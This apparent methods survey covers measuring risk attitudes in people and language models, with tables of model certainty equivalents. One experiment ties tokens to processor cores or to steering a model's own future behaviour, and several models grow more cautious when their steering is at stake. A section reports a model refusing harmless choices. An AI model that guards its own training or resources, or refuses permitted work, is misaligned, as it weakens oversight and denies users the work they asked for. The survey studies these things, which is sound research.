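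If every answer has an independent random error of the same typical size, the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps. Wakker and Deneffe calculate that the ninth value will have about three times the error of the first. They recommend checking the sequence with a different pair of reference outcomes. For example, the researcher can set the lower reference outcome to 0 and find the upper outcome that again takes the agent from 16 to 36. For A, this upper outcome is 4. The same pair should then take A from 36 to 64 and from 64 to 100. If it does not, either the answers contain errors or the agent's preferences do not fit the theory.

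Price lists for separate gambles are not chained, so a bad answer to one does not affect the others. Combining them requires fitting formulas for u and w (see "Fitting the two functions to the choices"), and a wrong formula can cause larger errors than noise does, as agent B's estimates from the three lists show.

### Putting the questions to a language model

Experimenters can ask a model far more questions than a person would tolerate. Wakker and Deneffe list the additional questions as a drawback of the trade-off method, along with the effort of comparing two gambles at once. With a model, these mainly take computing time. Researchers can repeat each question until they know the indifference point precisely before moving on to the next step. Averaging a hundred independent answers cuts the random error to a tenth of that of a single answer. It does not reduce a constant bias, such as a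 tendency to answer in round numbers, which would still carry over into later steps.

Starting a new conversation for each question also prevents two problems that arise with people. People who notice that their answers shape later gambles can exaggerate early to get better prizes, and people who remember their answers can repeat them to seem consistent. Jia and colleagues cleared the history between sets but kept all three lists of a set in one conversation, so the model saw its answer to the first list before answering the second. Asking about each row of a list separately can also reveal inconsistent answers. A prompt that requests a single switching row, as Tanaka and colleagues did with people, produces one switch even if the agent would have gone back and forth when asked about each row.

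Models may recognize the questions. Allais's gambles and the Holt–Laury payoffs appear in many papers and textbooks, often next to the typical human answers and the answers that expected utility requires, and a model might repeat either. Researchers can check for this by multiplying every payoff in a list by an unusual factor, such as 1.37 or 0.83. An agent with a power utility function will switch at the same row as before. If a model switches at the same row in two rescaled versions but at a different row in the published one, recall is a likely explanation.

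The trade-off method seems well suited to these conditions because its gambles depend on the agent's own answers, so they are unlikely to match any published list. A single search of preprints in December 2026 found no study using the method on a language model, though it may have missed one.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Outside the laboratory, agents usually have to estimate the odds themselves. Suppose that agent B will receive 100 if a regulator approves a certain drug, and otherwise nothing, and values this bet at 36. As with Bob's coin bet, reading B's belief directly from the price would give too low a probability, in this case 36%. B weights a probability p as p², so B thinks approval is 60% likely. Neth shows how to separate belief from risk attitude for agents of the kind that Buchak describes.

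Separating utility from probability weighting depends on finding events that the agent considers equally likely. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and the agent is offered a prize on one of them. If the agent doesn't care which ticket carries the prize, it must consider all the tickets equally likely to win. This holds whatever the agent's attitude to risk, because the options can differ only in the probability of the prize. The agent then assigns a probability of 0.6 to the event that one of the first 60 tickets wins.

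The researcher can now measure the weighting function by finding certainty equivalents for bets on different numbers of tickets. B values a bet that pays 100 on any of 60 tickets at 36, which with linear utility means w(0.6) = 0.36. Applying the inverse of w to the price of the bet on the drug gives a belief of 0.6. The researcher can also find the belief more directly by asking how many tickets make B indifferent between a prize on those tickets and the same prize on approval. The answer is 60, and the researcher doesn't need to know u or w to get it.

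Neth's method for measuring risk attitude requires knowing the agent's utility function in advance. Otherwise, the price of 36 for 60 tickets would fit agent A, with a square-root utility and no weighting, just as well. The trade-off method can supply the utility function because it works with events with unstated probabilities, provided that the agent gives the event the same weight in every question. A full measurement would therefore use trade-offs to find u, then lottery tickets to find w, and finally measure the agent's belief about the event itself.

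The ticket comparison also assumes that the agent values a bet on an event it considers 60% likely the same as a bet on 60 tickets out of 100. Many people prefer known odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. Such a person might consider approval 60% likely but still swap a bet on it for a bet on 50 tickets, which would lead a researcher to underestimate their belief. In *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues extended the trade-off method to test whether utility is the same for known and unknown probabilities, as several theories of ambiguity aversion assume.

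### A minimum set of questions

If utility is a power function and the weighting function is Prelec's with both parameters free, three error-free certainty equivalents are enough to determine a, α and β for agents like A and B. Two can come from gambles that otherwise pay nothing, at different probabilities, and the third needs a low outcome above zero. This leaves no spare answers with which to test the formulas, so a usable set has to be larger. The following questions, with the two agents' certainty equivalents, are about the least that will do for gains:

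| Gamble | A | B | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Response to a small probability |
| 50% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 25 | 25 | Response to a middling probability |
| 95% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 90.25 | 90.25 | Response to a near-certainty |
| 50% chance of 100, otherwise 36 | 64 | 52 | Separates utility from weighting |
| 5% chance of 100, otherwise 36 | 38.4 | 36.2 | Separates them at a small probability |
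| 25% chance of 100, 25% chance of 64, otherwise 36 | 56.3 | 45.3 | Tests the rank-dependent formula |

The probabilities need to range from near 0 to near 1 because an inverse-S curve departs furthest from expected utility's predictions near the ends. A set of only 50/50 gambles, like the one Mikaelson and colleagues used, can reveal at most w(0.5). At small probabilities, A and B differ by only about 2 units, so the sure amounts must be closely spaced there.

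The three-outcome gamble serves as a test because the two-outcome gambles already predict its value. If w(0.25) = 0.0625 and w(0.5) = 0.25, as for B, the outcomes 100, 64 and 36 must have weights of 0.0625, 0.1875 and 0.75, and the certainty equivalent must be 45.3. With two outcomes, any theory that gives some weight to the better outcome and the rest to the worse one can match the answers. Einsiedler used people's certainty equivalents for two-outcome gambles to compare expected utility, cumulative prospect theory and a disappointment-based theory, and found that their mathematical forms rule out little conceivable behavior. A good fit to such gambles is therefore weak evidence for a theory.

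Estimating λ also requires gambles with losses. Gambles that involve only losses measure the utility and weighting functions below the reference point, and gambles that mix gains with losses put the two sides on a common scale. A mixed gamble alone does not determine λ, because the estimate depends on the utility and weighting functions. Tversky and Kahneman's median student needed an even chance of winning 202 to accept an even chance of losing 100. This implies a λ of 2.02 if utility is linear and gains and losses have equal weights, but 1.86 if the utility exponent is 0.88 for both gains and losses.

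## Choosing the outcomes and who receives them

A test of risk preferences only works if the outcome matters to the agent. Experimenters can make outcomes matter to people by paying them. Holt and Laury drew one row of each list at random and played it for cash, with prizes of up to $346.50. A language model that "wins" $20 receives nothing. Mikaelson and colleagues add that models cannot currently buy more processors for themselves and do not need money to keep running, so losing money may matter less to them than to a person.

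### What a model's answer can mean

Suppose a model chooses a sure $9 over a 50% chance of $20. It may be expressing a preference of its own, guessing what its user would want, recommending what a sensible person should do, or reporting the result of a calculation. The wording of the prompt makes some of these interpretations more plausible than others.

A prompt can ask for a model's own preference by making the model the player. Mikaelson and colleagues told models "YOU are playing a choice game" and asked them to assess which option was better for them. They used made-up tokens because training data contain a lot about how people gamble with money, and a model might repeat it. But a model addressed directly may still not answer for itself. When Llama 4 Maverick explained its choices between bare gambles, it treated the decision maker's risk preferences as unspecified and assumed a default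 that changed with the size of the stake.

A prompt that has the model act for someone else, without describing that person's attitude to risk, encourages it to guess what the person would choose. Such prompts suit tests of what Clatterbuck and colleagues call a proxy agent, an assistant that should copy its user's risk attitude, but the tester also needs the user's own choices to judge the guess. A prompt that asks "What should I do?", or gives the model a professional role with duties to others, encourages it to give advice. These prompts suit tests of what they call an off-the-shelf tool, whose risk attitude the developer sets or limits. Many prompts mix these readings. For example, Buchanan and Foster told models to choose which of two options they preferred for "your annual financial portfolio", although the models had no portfolio.

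Stating the expected value in the prompt, or telling the model to maximize its winnings, encourages it to calculate. *More Than Just Style* (2026) compared answers to the same gambles with and without the expected payoffs, using models with two contrasting personality settings, T and F. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding these numbers changed 82.5% of choices under T and 50.0% under F, even though the model could have calculated them from the gamble. Some of these changes may be choice noise, which a tester can measure by repeating the original prompt.

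A model may also copy a preference it has read about. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a test for this with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which trade one for one. The prompt states that people prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chooses between sure amounts and a lottery that pays either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Because the currencies have equal value, the lottery is always worth 10 Tenits. A model that accepts fewer than 10 Tenits instead of the lottery is giving up money to follow a preference stated in the prompt.

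Asking a model how it feels about an outcome does not settle which reading is right. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) collected ten models' ratings of how they felt about gaining and losing money, and their choices in two tasks. The ratings followed regular patterns, but they did not reliably explain the choices better than a utility function over the money did. When models rated gains and losses in isolation, they reported feelings of different strength for gains and losses of the same size, but most models' choices showed little sign of this asymmetry.

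### Tokens for the model, a person or another AI

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether the recipient matters by giving nine models the token gamble described earlier, a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. In one version the model chose for itself. In the others it represented a person or another AI system and had to estimate what that recipient would prefer.

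The gamble has an expected value of 10, but a strict expected-value maximizer scores either 9.5 or 10.5 on this list, depending on what it chooses when the sure amount is also 10. It prefers the gamble to a sure 9, and a sure 11 to the gamble. If it takes the sure 10, its switch falls between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve puts the certainty equivalent halfway between them, at 9.5. If it takes the gamble instead, it scores 10.5.

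Because the list has no amounts between 9 and 10, a slightly cautious agent with a true certainty equivalent of 9.1 would also score 9.5. This is why the 95% confidence interval for a score of 9.50 usually runs from 9.02 to 9.98.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
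| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |

Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients more than chance would explain, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient. Opus, Llama and Kimi treated all three recipients differently, while Gemini and GLM treated only the person differently. Opus was more cautious with its own tokens than with another AI's, while Llama and Kimi were more cautious with the other AI's tokens.

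Some of these differences are more informative than others. Llama's three scores all lie between 9.5 and 10.5, so a risk-neutral agent could produce them by handling the tie at 10 differently. Opus, Kimi and GLM usually accepted a sure 9 tokens on a person's behalf, which gives up one token of expected value. When choosing for a person, Kimi and Opus had risk premiums of 2.24 and 2.02 tokens, about a fifth of the gamble's expected value.

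This extra caution may reflect a reasonable estimate of people's risk preferences. Tversky and Kahneman's median student valued a 50% chance of $100 at $36, which is proportional to 7.2 tokens here. By that standard, Kimi and Opus came close, while the models that answered 9.50 for a person estimated a typical person poorly. But a model might also be cautious because it treats gambling with someone else's winnings as requiring more care. A tester could distinguish these explanations by stating that the person is indifferent to risk. The extra caution should then disappear if it came from an estimate of the person's preferences.

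### Attaching a consequence to the tokens

Mikaelson and colleagues then kept the same gamble and added a short explanation of what the tokens would determine. For an AI recipient, more tokens meant either more processor cores or future responses steered more strongly toward helpful and aligned behavior. For a person, each token was worth $10. The table shows how far each certainty equivalent moved from the same recipient's score when the tokens had no stated consequence. A negative number means more caution, an asterisk marks a shift that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a dash marks answers with no clear switching point.

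| Model | Itself: cores | Itself: steering | Other AI: cores | Other AI: steering | Person: money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.51* | −1.06* | −0.89* | −1.18* | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.22* | −0.31* | −0.25* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.67* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.06 | −0.32* | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
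| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | – | – | – | −0.10* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.10 | −0.45* | 0.14* | −0.26* | −0.35* |
| Kimi K3 | −0.29* | −0.73* | −0.28 | −0.59* | 0.39* |
| GLM-5.2 | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.27* | −0.24* | 0.02 |

Eight of the nine models responded to at least one consequence, although Qwen's only reliable response was a shift of a tenth of a token. Eighteen of the 20 reliable shifts were toward caution. Most were small, and only Opus's two responses to steering exceeded one token, the gap between neighboring sure amounts. When steering was attached, Opus was about as cautious for itself and for another AI as it already was for a person.

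Steering produced more caution than processor cores wherever their effects differed reliably. This was true of Opus and DeepSeek for both AI recipients, and of Llama and Kimi when they chose for themselves. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that steering may have a stronger effect because it changes the model's behavior directly, while processor cores are only a resource.

The effects of recipient and money were roughly additive. Gemini was 0.39 tokens more cautious when choosing for a person than for itself, and a further 0.67 when the person's tokens were worth money, for a total of 1.06. Seven models were more cautious with a person's money than with their own plain tokens, by 0.27 tokens (Sonnet) to 1.42 (Kimi).

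The models were responding to a described consequence, and Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to convince them that anyone would receive processors, steering or money. They also gave no exchange rate between tokens and cores or steering, so a model had to guess how much difference a token would make.

### Larger stakes

In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a dollar gamble in steps from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value with equal probability, so the largest paid $5 million or $15 million. They paired each gamble with 41 evenly spaced sure amounts, which gave a much finer measurement than the token list.

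Four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. The risk premiums of Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from about 5% of the gamble's expected value when that value was $10 to about 15% when it was $10 million. Sonnet 5's rose from 10% to 24%, so it valued the $10 million gamble at about $7.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 9.50 in every token test, was risk neutral at $10 but had a premium of about 8% at $10 million. The two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake.

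The prompt may have contributed to the two open-weight models' neutrality, because it printed each gamble's expected value and asked for reasoning. The same models were risk-averse in another set of bare dollar gambles, with expected values from $4 to $200. Llama's premium was about 15% of the expected value for an even chance of $8 or nothing, and about 38% for an even chance of $400 or nothing. Qwen took every sure amount offered in the gambles with the widest spread. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the spread of the payoffs, so confirming this explanation would require a direct test with and without the printed expected value. The four frontier models also saw the expected value but departed from it at high stakes, so they were not simply choosing the larger number.

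### Real and hypothetical money

People grow more cautious as stakes rise mainly when the money is real. Holt and Laury multiplied the payoffs in their ten-row list by 20, 50 and 90, and had people answer for hypothetical money, real money or both. The table shows the average number of safe choices. A risk-neutral person would make four.

| Payoffs | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Original (at most $3.85) | – | 5.2 |
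| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Of the 93 people who made both hypothetical and real choices at 20 times the original payoffs, 44 were more cautious with real money, 7 were less cautious and 42 showed no change. Only 19 people made choices at 50 times the original payoffs and 18 at 90 times, but 6 of those 18 refused any risk of receiving the lowest payoff, $9. Holt and Laury concluded that people facing hypothetical choices underestimate how strongly they would avoid a large real risk.

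Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that the large real payoffs always came after the other lists, so earlier answers could have influenced the result. Holt and Laury responded in 2005 with an experiment in which each person answered a single list. Multiplying the payoffs by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 with hypothetical money. Barreda and colleagues (2011) summarize other studies in which people took more risks when payoffs were hypothetical or small. However, some later experiments with ordinary stakes found little or no difference between paid and unpaid answers.

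The four frontier models grew more cautious as payoffs rose even though they were paid nothing, whereas Holt and Laury's participants did so only when the money was real. But Holt and Laury multiplied payoffs by at most 90, while Mikaelson and colleagues multiplied them by a million, and people might also become more cautious about a hypothetical $10 million. Holt and Laury also did not show people the expected payoffs. A fair comparison would use the same amounts and wording for people and models.

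Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the models' growing caution. The models may be reproducing human behavior from their training data, or their later training may have taught them to take more care when a decision has larger consequences. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Diminishing value or dislike of risk

Caution may grow with the stakes without any change in attitude to risk. For the gambles in the stakes experiment, a person who owns $100,000 and maximizes expected utility, where utility is the logarithm of total wealth, would have a risk premium close to zero at an expected value of $10, 1.1% at $10,000, 6.4% at $100,000, 12.0% at $1 million and 13.2% at $10 million. The premium rises even though the utility function stays the same and the person does not distort probabilities, because an extra million is worth less to someone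 who already has several.

This could account for much of the rise in a model's premium if the model answers as an ordinary person would. It does not explain caution at the lowest stake, because a premium of 5% on a $10 gamble fits logarithmic utility only for someone who owns about $15.

The same problem arises with any good. Suppose an agent has work for only 12 processor cores and values each of those equally. A 50% chance of 20 cores is worth a sure 6 to this agent, a premium of 4 cores, even though the agent is risk neutral about the amount of work it gets done. Another agent that values every core equally but gives a 50% chance a weight of only 0.3 would also value the gamble at 6.

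Shrinking the gamble separates these two agents. For a 50% chance of 10 cores, the first agent's certainty equivalent is 5, the risk-neutral value, while the second agent's is 3. But changing the scale does not separate every pair of agents. Agent A from the previous section, with square-root utility, and agent B, with the pessimistic weighting function p², both value a 50% chance of any prize at a quarter of the prize.

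The trade-off method can separate those two, but a tester would have to repeat it for each good, since the value of money and processor cores may diminish at different rates. A tester can also measure diminishing value without involving risk, for example by finding how much money the agent would give up for a first batch of 10 cores and for a second. A third option is to choose a good whose units should matter equally, such as the number of different people who each receive $10, because $10 is worth as much to the tenth person as to the first.

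Mikaelson and colleagues did not separately measure how the value of additional units diminishes, so their premiums reflect both this effect and attitude to risk. They argue that risk-neutral choices are easier to interpret. If a model maximizes the expected amount of a good, and nothing suggests that additional units become more valuable as the amount grows, its choices are strong evidence of risk neutrality.

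### Refusals

Models sometimes refuse to choose. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It always refused when choosing tokens for itself, even when the choice had no consequences, and it refused 69% of the time when choosing for a person. It refused least often when choosing for another AI. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused in more than 17,000 calls each.

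Dropping the refusals can distort a certainty equivalent. Suppose a model refuses 69 of 100 repeats of a question and takes the sure amount in 20 of the other 31. It then takes the sure amount in 65% of its valid answers. If it had answered every time, that share could have been anywhere from 20% to 89%. A tester should therefore report the refusal rate for each recipient and sure amount next to the estimate, and give no certainty equivalent where refusals leave the range this wide.

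A refusal could mean that the model cannot rank the options, which would violate the completeness axiom, or it could have nothing to do with preferences. Opus 5.5 refused up to a third of calls for some gambles with no stated recipient or purpose. In one realistic scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. Mikaelson and colleagues could not find the cause because the provider's safety filter returned a refusal code without a reason. A useful check is to offer a choice between a sure 5 tokens and a sure 10 in the same wording, since a model that refuses this too is not refusing because of risk.

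Answers outside the menu raise a similar problem. Buchanan and Foster measured the probability that each model gave to the permitted letters. For most models it was close to 100%, but Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to other tokens. When they estimated risk aversion from repeated answers, they excluded invalid replies and reported their frequency separately.

### What a tester has to state

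Someone reading a reported risk premium needs to know four things about the outcomes behind it:

- Unit: what the amounts count, and what a unit can buy or change. In the bare gambles, six of eight models gave similar answers for dollars and for tokens, but Llama and Kimi were closer to risk neutral with tokens.
- Size: the smallest and largest amounts, and any wealth that the prompt gives the recipient. GPT-5.6's neutrality at $10 did not extend to $10 million, so the amounts should cover those in the intended use.
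- Recipient: who gets the outcome, and whether the model is to choose for itself, estimate the recipient's wishes or give advice. If the recipient is a person, the tester should also state what the model knows about them.
- Reality of payment: what the prompt promises and what the recipient actually gets. If a study compares paid people with unpaid models, it should include a group of unpaid people, because payment alone can change the answers.

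## Checking that answers survive changes of wording, order and framing

With enough repeats, a tester can measure a certainty equivalent to within a hundredth of a token, but swapping the prompt's two options might change the result. For this reason, designers of psychological questionnaires check both test-retest reliability, which is agreement between repeated runs of the same questionnaire, and parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between different versions that should measure the same thing. Mikaelson and colleagues measured both for language models, calling them sampling stability and perturbation stability.

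### Repeating a prompt and changing it

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) show why repeating a prompt is not enough. They had six models estimate what a person with stated preferences would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For some questions, the models estimated the most the person would pay for a single item. For others, they estimated how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and a second offer.

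The two types of answer should fit together. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for flight X and $240 for flight Y. If X costs $250 and Y costs $220, buying X leaves the person $50 better off and buying Y leaves them $20 better off. The model should therefore answer that Y has to become $30 cheaper to match X. Ford and colleagues split each answer into three parts:

answer = value under the best-fitting utility function + persistent discrepancy + random error.

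Averaging over repeats reduces random error but not persistent discrepancies. The persistent discrepancies were large and occurred mainly between the two types of question, so no single set of dollar values could reproduce a model's answers.

The same reasoning applies to certainty equivalents. Suppose a tester averages over K versions of a prompt, chosen at random from all the acceptable ones, and runs the whole list of sure amounts n times with each version. Let σ be the standard deviation of the differences between versions and s the standard deviation between runs of one version. The typical error of the average is then

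√(σ²/K + s²/(Kn)).

Suppose the standard deviation of answers is σ = 0.4 tokens between versions of a question and s = 0.3 tokens between runs of the same version. Running a single version 50 times leaves an error of 0.40 tokens, almost all of it due to the choice of version. Splitting the same 50 runs across ten versions, with five runs each, reduces the error to 0.13 tokens.

### A protocol

To find out which features of a prompt matter, a tester can start from a base prompt and change one feature at a time, keeping the amounts, probabilities and recipient fixed. The following changes cover the effects that experiments on language models have found most often:

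| Feature | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Order | Gamble first, or sure amount first |
| Labels | "A" and "B", the same letters swapped, or neutral symbols |
| Probabilities | "50%", "0.50", "5 in 10 times", or "50% chance of 20, otherwise 0" |
| Answer format | A letter, free text, or structured data that a program can read |
| Presentation | All the sure amounts in one prompt, or each in a fresh conversation |
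| Reasoning | Answer only, or an explanation followed by an answer |
| Tone | Plain, casual, legal, or written for a child |
| Irrelevant additions | A greeting, the day of the week, or a fact about rocks |
| Gains and losses | Win an amount, or receive a larger amount and lose part of it |

Order and labels need separate tests. If the first option is always called "A", a model that favors it could be responding to the position or to the letter. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that position was the cause in their experiments.

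Testers sometimes have to judge whether a change should affect the answer. Mikaelson and colleagues tested the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt. "It is a Tuesday" is clearly irrelevant, but another of their sentences states that the tokens convert to compute credits for the model. An agent that wants computing power has a reason to respond to this, and the researchers treated a similar statement as a real change to the decision in their experiment on consequences. Some of their rewordings tell the model that its goal is to maximize its tokens, which comes close to telling it to ignore risk. Testers should report changes like these separately from the irrelevant ones.

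Adding each of three related sentences to a question separately helps to explain why a model's answers shift. In one set, Mikaelson and colleagues tell the model that most people choose the certain amount, that most people choose the uncertain option, or only that people answer such questions every day. If the first two statements move the model's answers in opposite directions, the model is following the hint. If all three move them in the same direction, the extra sentence itself is the more likely cause, whatever its content.

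### Stability across OpenAI generations and frontier models

Mikaelson and colleagues ran their stability experiment on the token gamble described earlier. They tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations (GPT-4 to GPT-5.6) and in three sizes (nano, mini and full). They varied the answer format, the order, the presentation and whether the model explained itself before answering. They then tested four frontier models with 37 variants of the prompt's wording and layout and 31 variants of its content, most of which added a sentence. They left these models' reasoning at each provider's default setting.

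Sampling stability is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent across runs of the same prompt. Perturbation stability is the largest difference between the certainty equivalents from different versions of the prompt. For both measures, a larger number means a less stable model.

Among the OpenAI models, both spreads generally shrank from one generation to the next, and larger models had smaller spreads than smaller models of the same generation. There were a few exceptions around GPT-5.4, which Mikaelson and colleagues could not explain. The models also moved toward risk neutrality, though the smaller ones did so less steadily. The full-size model's certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. The mini model's certainty equivalent rose from 7.23 to 10.02 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, while the nano model's fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation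 to 7.06 in GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

The frontier models had these spreads, in tokens:

| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeats only) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording and layout | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Content | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
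| Presentation | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Opus 5 was by far the least stable of the four. The paper's text calls it the most stable, but this contradicts the table, where the numbers are spreads and a larger number means less stability. Chance does not explain its results, because with 50 repeats per sure amount, a standard deviation of 0.312 gives a standard error of about 0.04 tokens, far below the differences between versions.

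Showing Opus all the sure amounts together rather than one at a time shifts its choices by 1.46 tokens, more than the 1.12-token gap between its choices for itself and for a person. The comparison of recipients is still fair, because both prompts had the same format. But two researchers who used different formats could get estimates of Opus's caution that differ by more than the gap between recipients.

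The other models' answers may have shifted even where the table shows zero. The rows for wording and content cover only the steadiest 80% of the variants, so a few wordings could have changed the answer without affecting these rows. The sure amounts are also a whole token apart, so the test would miss a shift from 9.1 to 9.9.

Rows with different numbers of versions are also hard to compare, because the largest difference between versions tends to grow with the number of versions. If the versions differ only by normally distributed random error, the expected largest difference is 1.1 standard errors for two versions and 4.1 for thirty. A standard deviation across versions would avoid this problem. For Opus, chance alone would produce a largest difference of about 0.18 tokens among thirty versions, so its wording and content effects are real, but they do not show that wording matters almost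 as much as order.

### Expected value as an explanation

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they increasingly choose by calculating expected value, which is the same whether the gamble is listed first or second and whether its odds are written as 50% or 5 in 10. This would explain why stability and risk neutrality increased together. It also fits the finding that the older models were closer to risk neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning first. Both conditions make it easier to calculate the gamble's expected value and compare it with the sure amount.

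However, a model can be stable without maximizing expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested realistic scenarios in which models usually chose cautiously. In some, the bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Rewording these prompts moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. In others, the bad outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 of that distance. The models were about equally far from risk neutrality in both kinds of scenario. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore propose that stability depends on whether the prompt leads the model to a single rule, which could be "never let the bridge close" just as well as "maximize the expected amount".

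Newer models seem to differ from older ones mainly in how readily they act on expected value, so learning to calculate it probably doesn't explain their greater stability. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify 13,538 written answers in which older and newer models did not choose the option with the higher expected value. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and the value was rarely wrong. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 at 62%, GPT-4o at 52% and Llama 3.3 at 31%. In older models' answers, details of the story more often overrode the calculation. However, the answers came from scenarios and from tokens worth money rather than from the stability experiment, and a model's explanation may not show what determined its choice.

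Harder arithmetic would test the explanation more directly. The expected value of a 50% chance of 20 is obvious, but a 37% chance of 46.3, otherwise 8.9, takes some work to calculate. If stability comes from calculating, a model that has to answer without reasoning should be less stable on the second gamble than on the first. The explanation also implies that a steady score on an easy gamble is little evidence of how the model chooses when it doesn't follow the calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score barely changed in the stability experiment, but the model still became cautious at high stakes.

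### Position bias and a useless third option

Buchanan and Foster measured position bias by offering twelve models a choice between two identical portfolios. A model without the bias should give each label the same probability. Their index is

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

which is 1 for an even split, 0.5 for a split of 75 to 25, and 0 if the model always chooses the same label.

They also added a third portfolio to two different ones, with a lower expected return and a higher risk than either. Nobody who likes return and dislikes risk would choose it, and under the logit rule, adding it should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. If it multiplies or divides those odds by a factor F, with F at least 1, the index is 2/(1 + F). The index is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third.

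| Model | Identical portfolios | Useless third portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 |
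| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 |

Nine of the twelve models chose almost entirely by position when the portfolios were identical. A high score on either index is not always a good sign, because an agent that answered at random would score 1 on both. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest scores partly because it barely distinguishes between portfolios. The same difference in value moves its internal scores about a fortieth as much as Gemma 4's. A tester should therefore read these indices together with a test of whether the model reliably chooses the better option when there is one.

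Position bias affects choices between different portfolios, contrary to Buchanan and Foster's claim that it appears only when the two portfolios are the same and so has no economic consequence. In their own appendix, they swapped the portfolios and counted how often each of the seven open-weight models chose the same position again, which means that position had decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons in which a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of those in which the two portfolios had equal estimated utility. The bias is strongest near indifference, which is where a tester looks for a certainty equivalent.

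Presenting each choice in both orders removes much of the problem. Let v be the difference in scores that comes from the portfolios themselves, and b the advantage of the first position, which carries the label A. The score of A minus the score of B is v + b in the original order and −v + b after the swap, so subtracting the second result from the first and halving gives v. This works even if b varies between portfolio pairs, as long as it is the same in both orders of a given pair. Subtracting one constant from every choice would be less reliable, because Qwen3 8B's average bias favored the first position in one set of portfolio pairs and the second position in another.

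When a model's scores are unavailable, the tester can only pool the choices from both orders. Suppose v = 1 and b = 1.4. The model chooses the better portfolio 92% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second, which averages to 66%. Without position bias, the figure would be 73%. Pooling therefore makes the choices look noisier than they are, but it does not shift the certainty equivalent, because at v = 0 the two orders still average to 50%. A very strong bias does make the certainty equivalent hard to locate. If b = 8, the pooled share stays between 47% and 53% for every v from −5 to 5.

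Asking a model to reason before answering does not reliably reduce position bias. Buchanan and Foster found that four small models showed a stronger position bias when they gave an explanation before choosing than when they gave none. Llama 3.1 8B's odds of choosing the first of two equally good portfolios were about 1.2 to 1 without an explanation and about 14 to 1 after one, while Qwen3 8B switched from favoring the first position to favoring the second.

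### Outcomes seen alone or together

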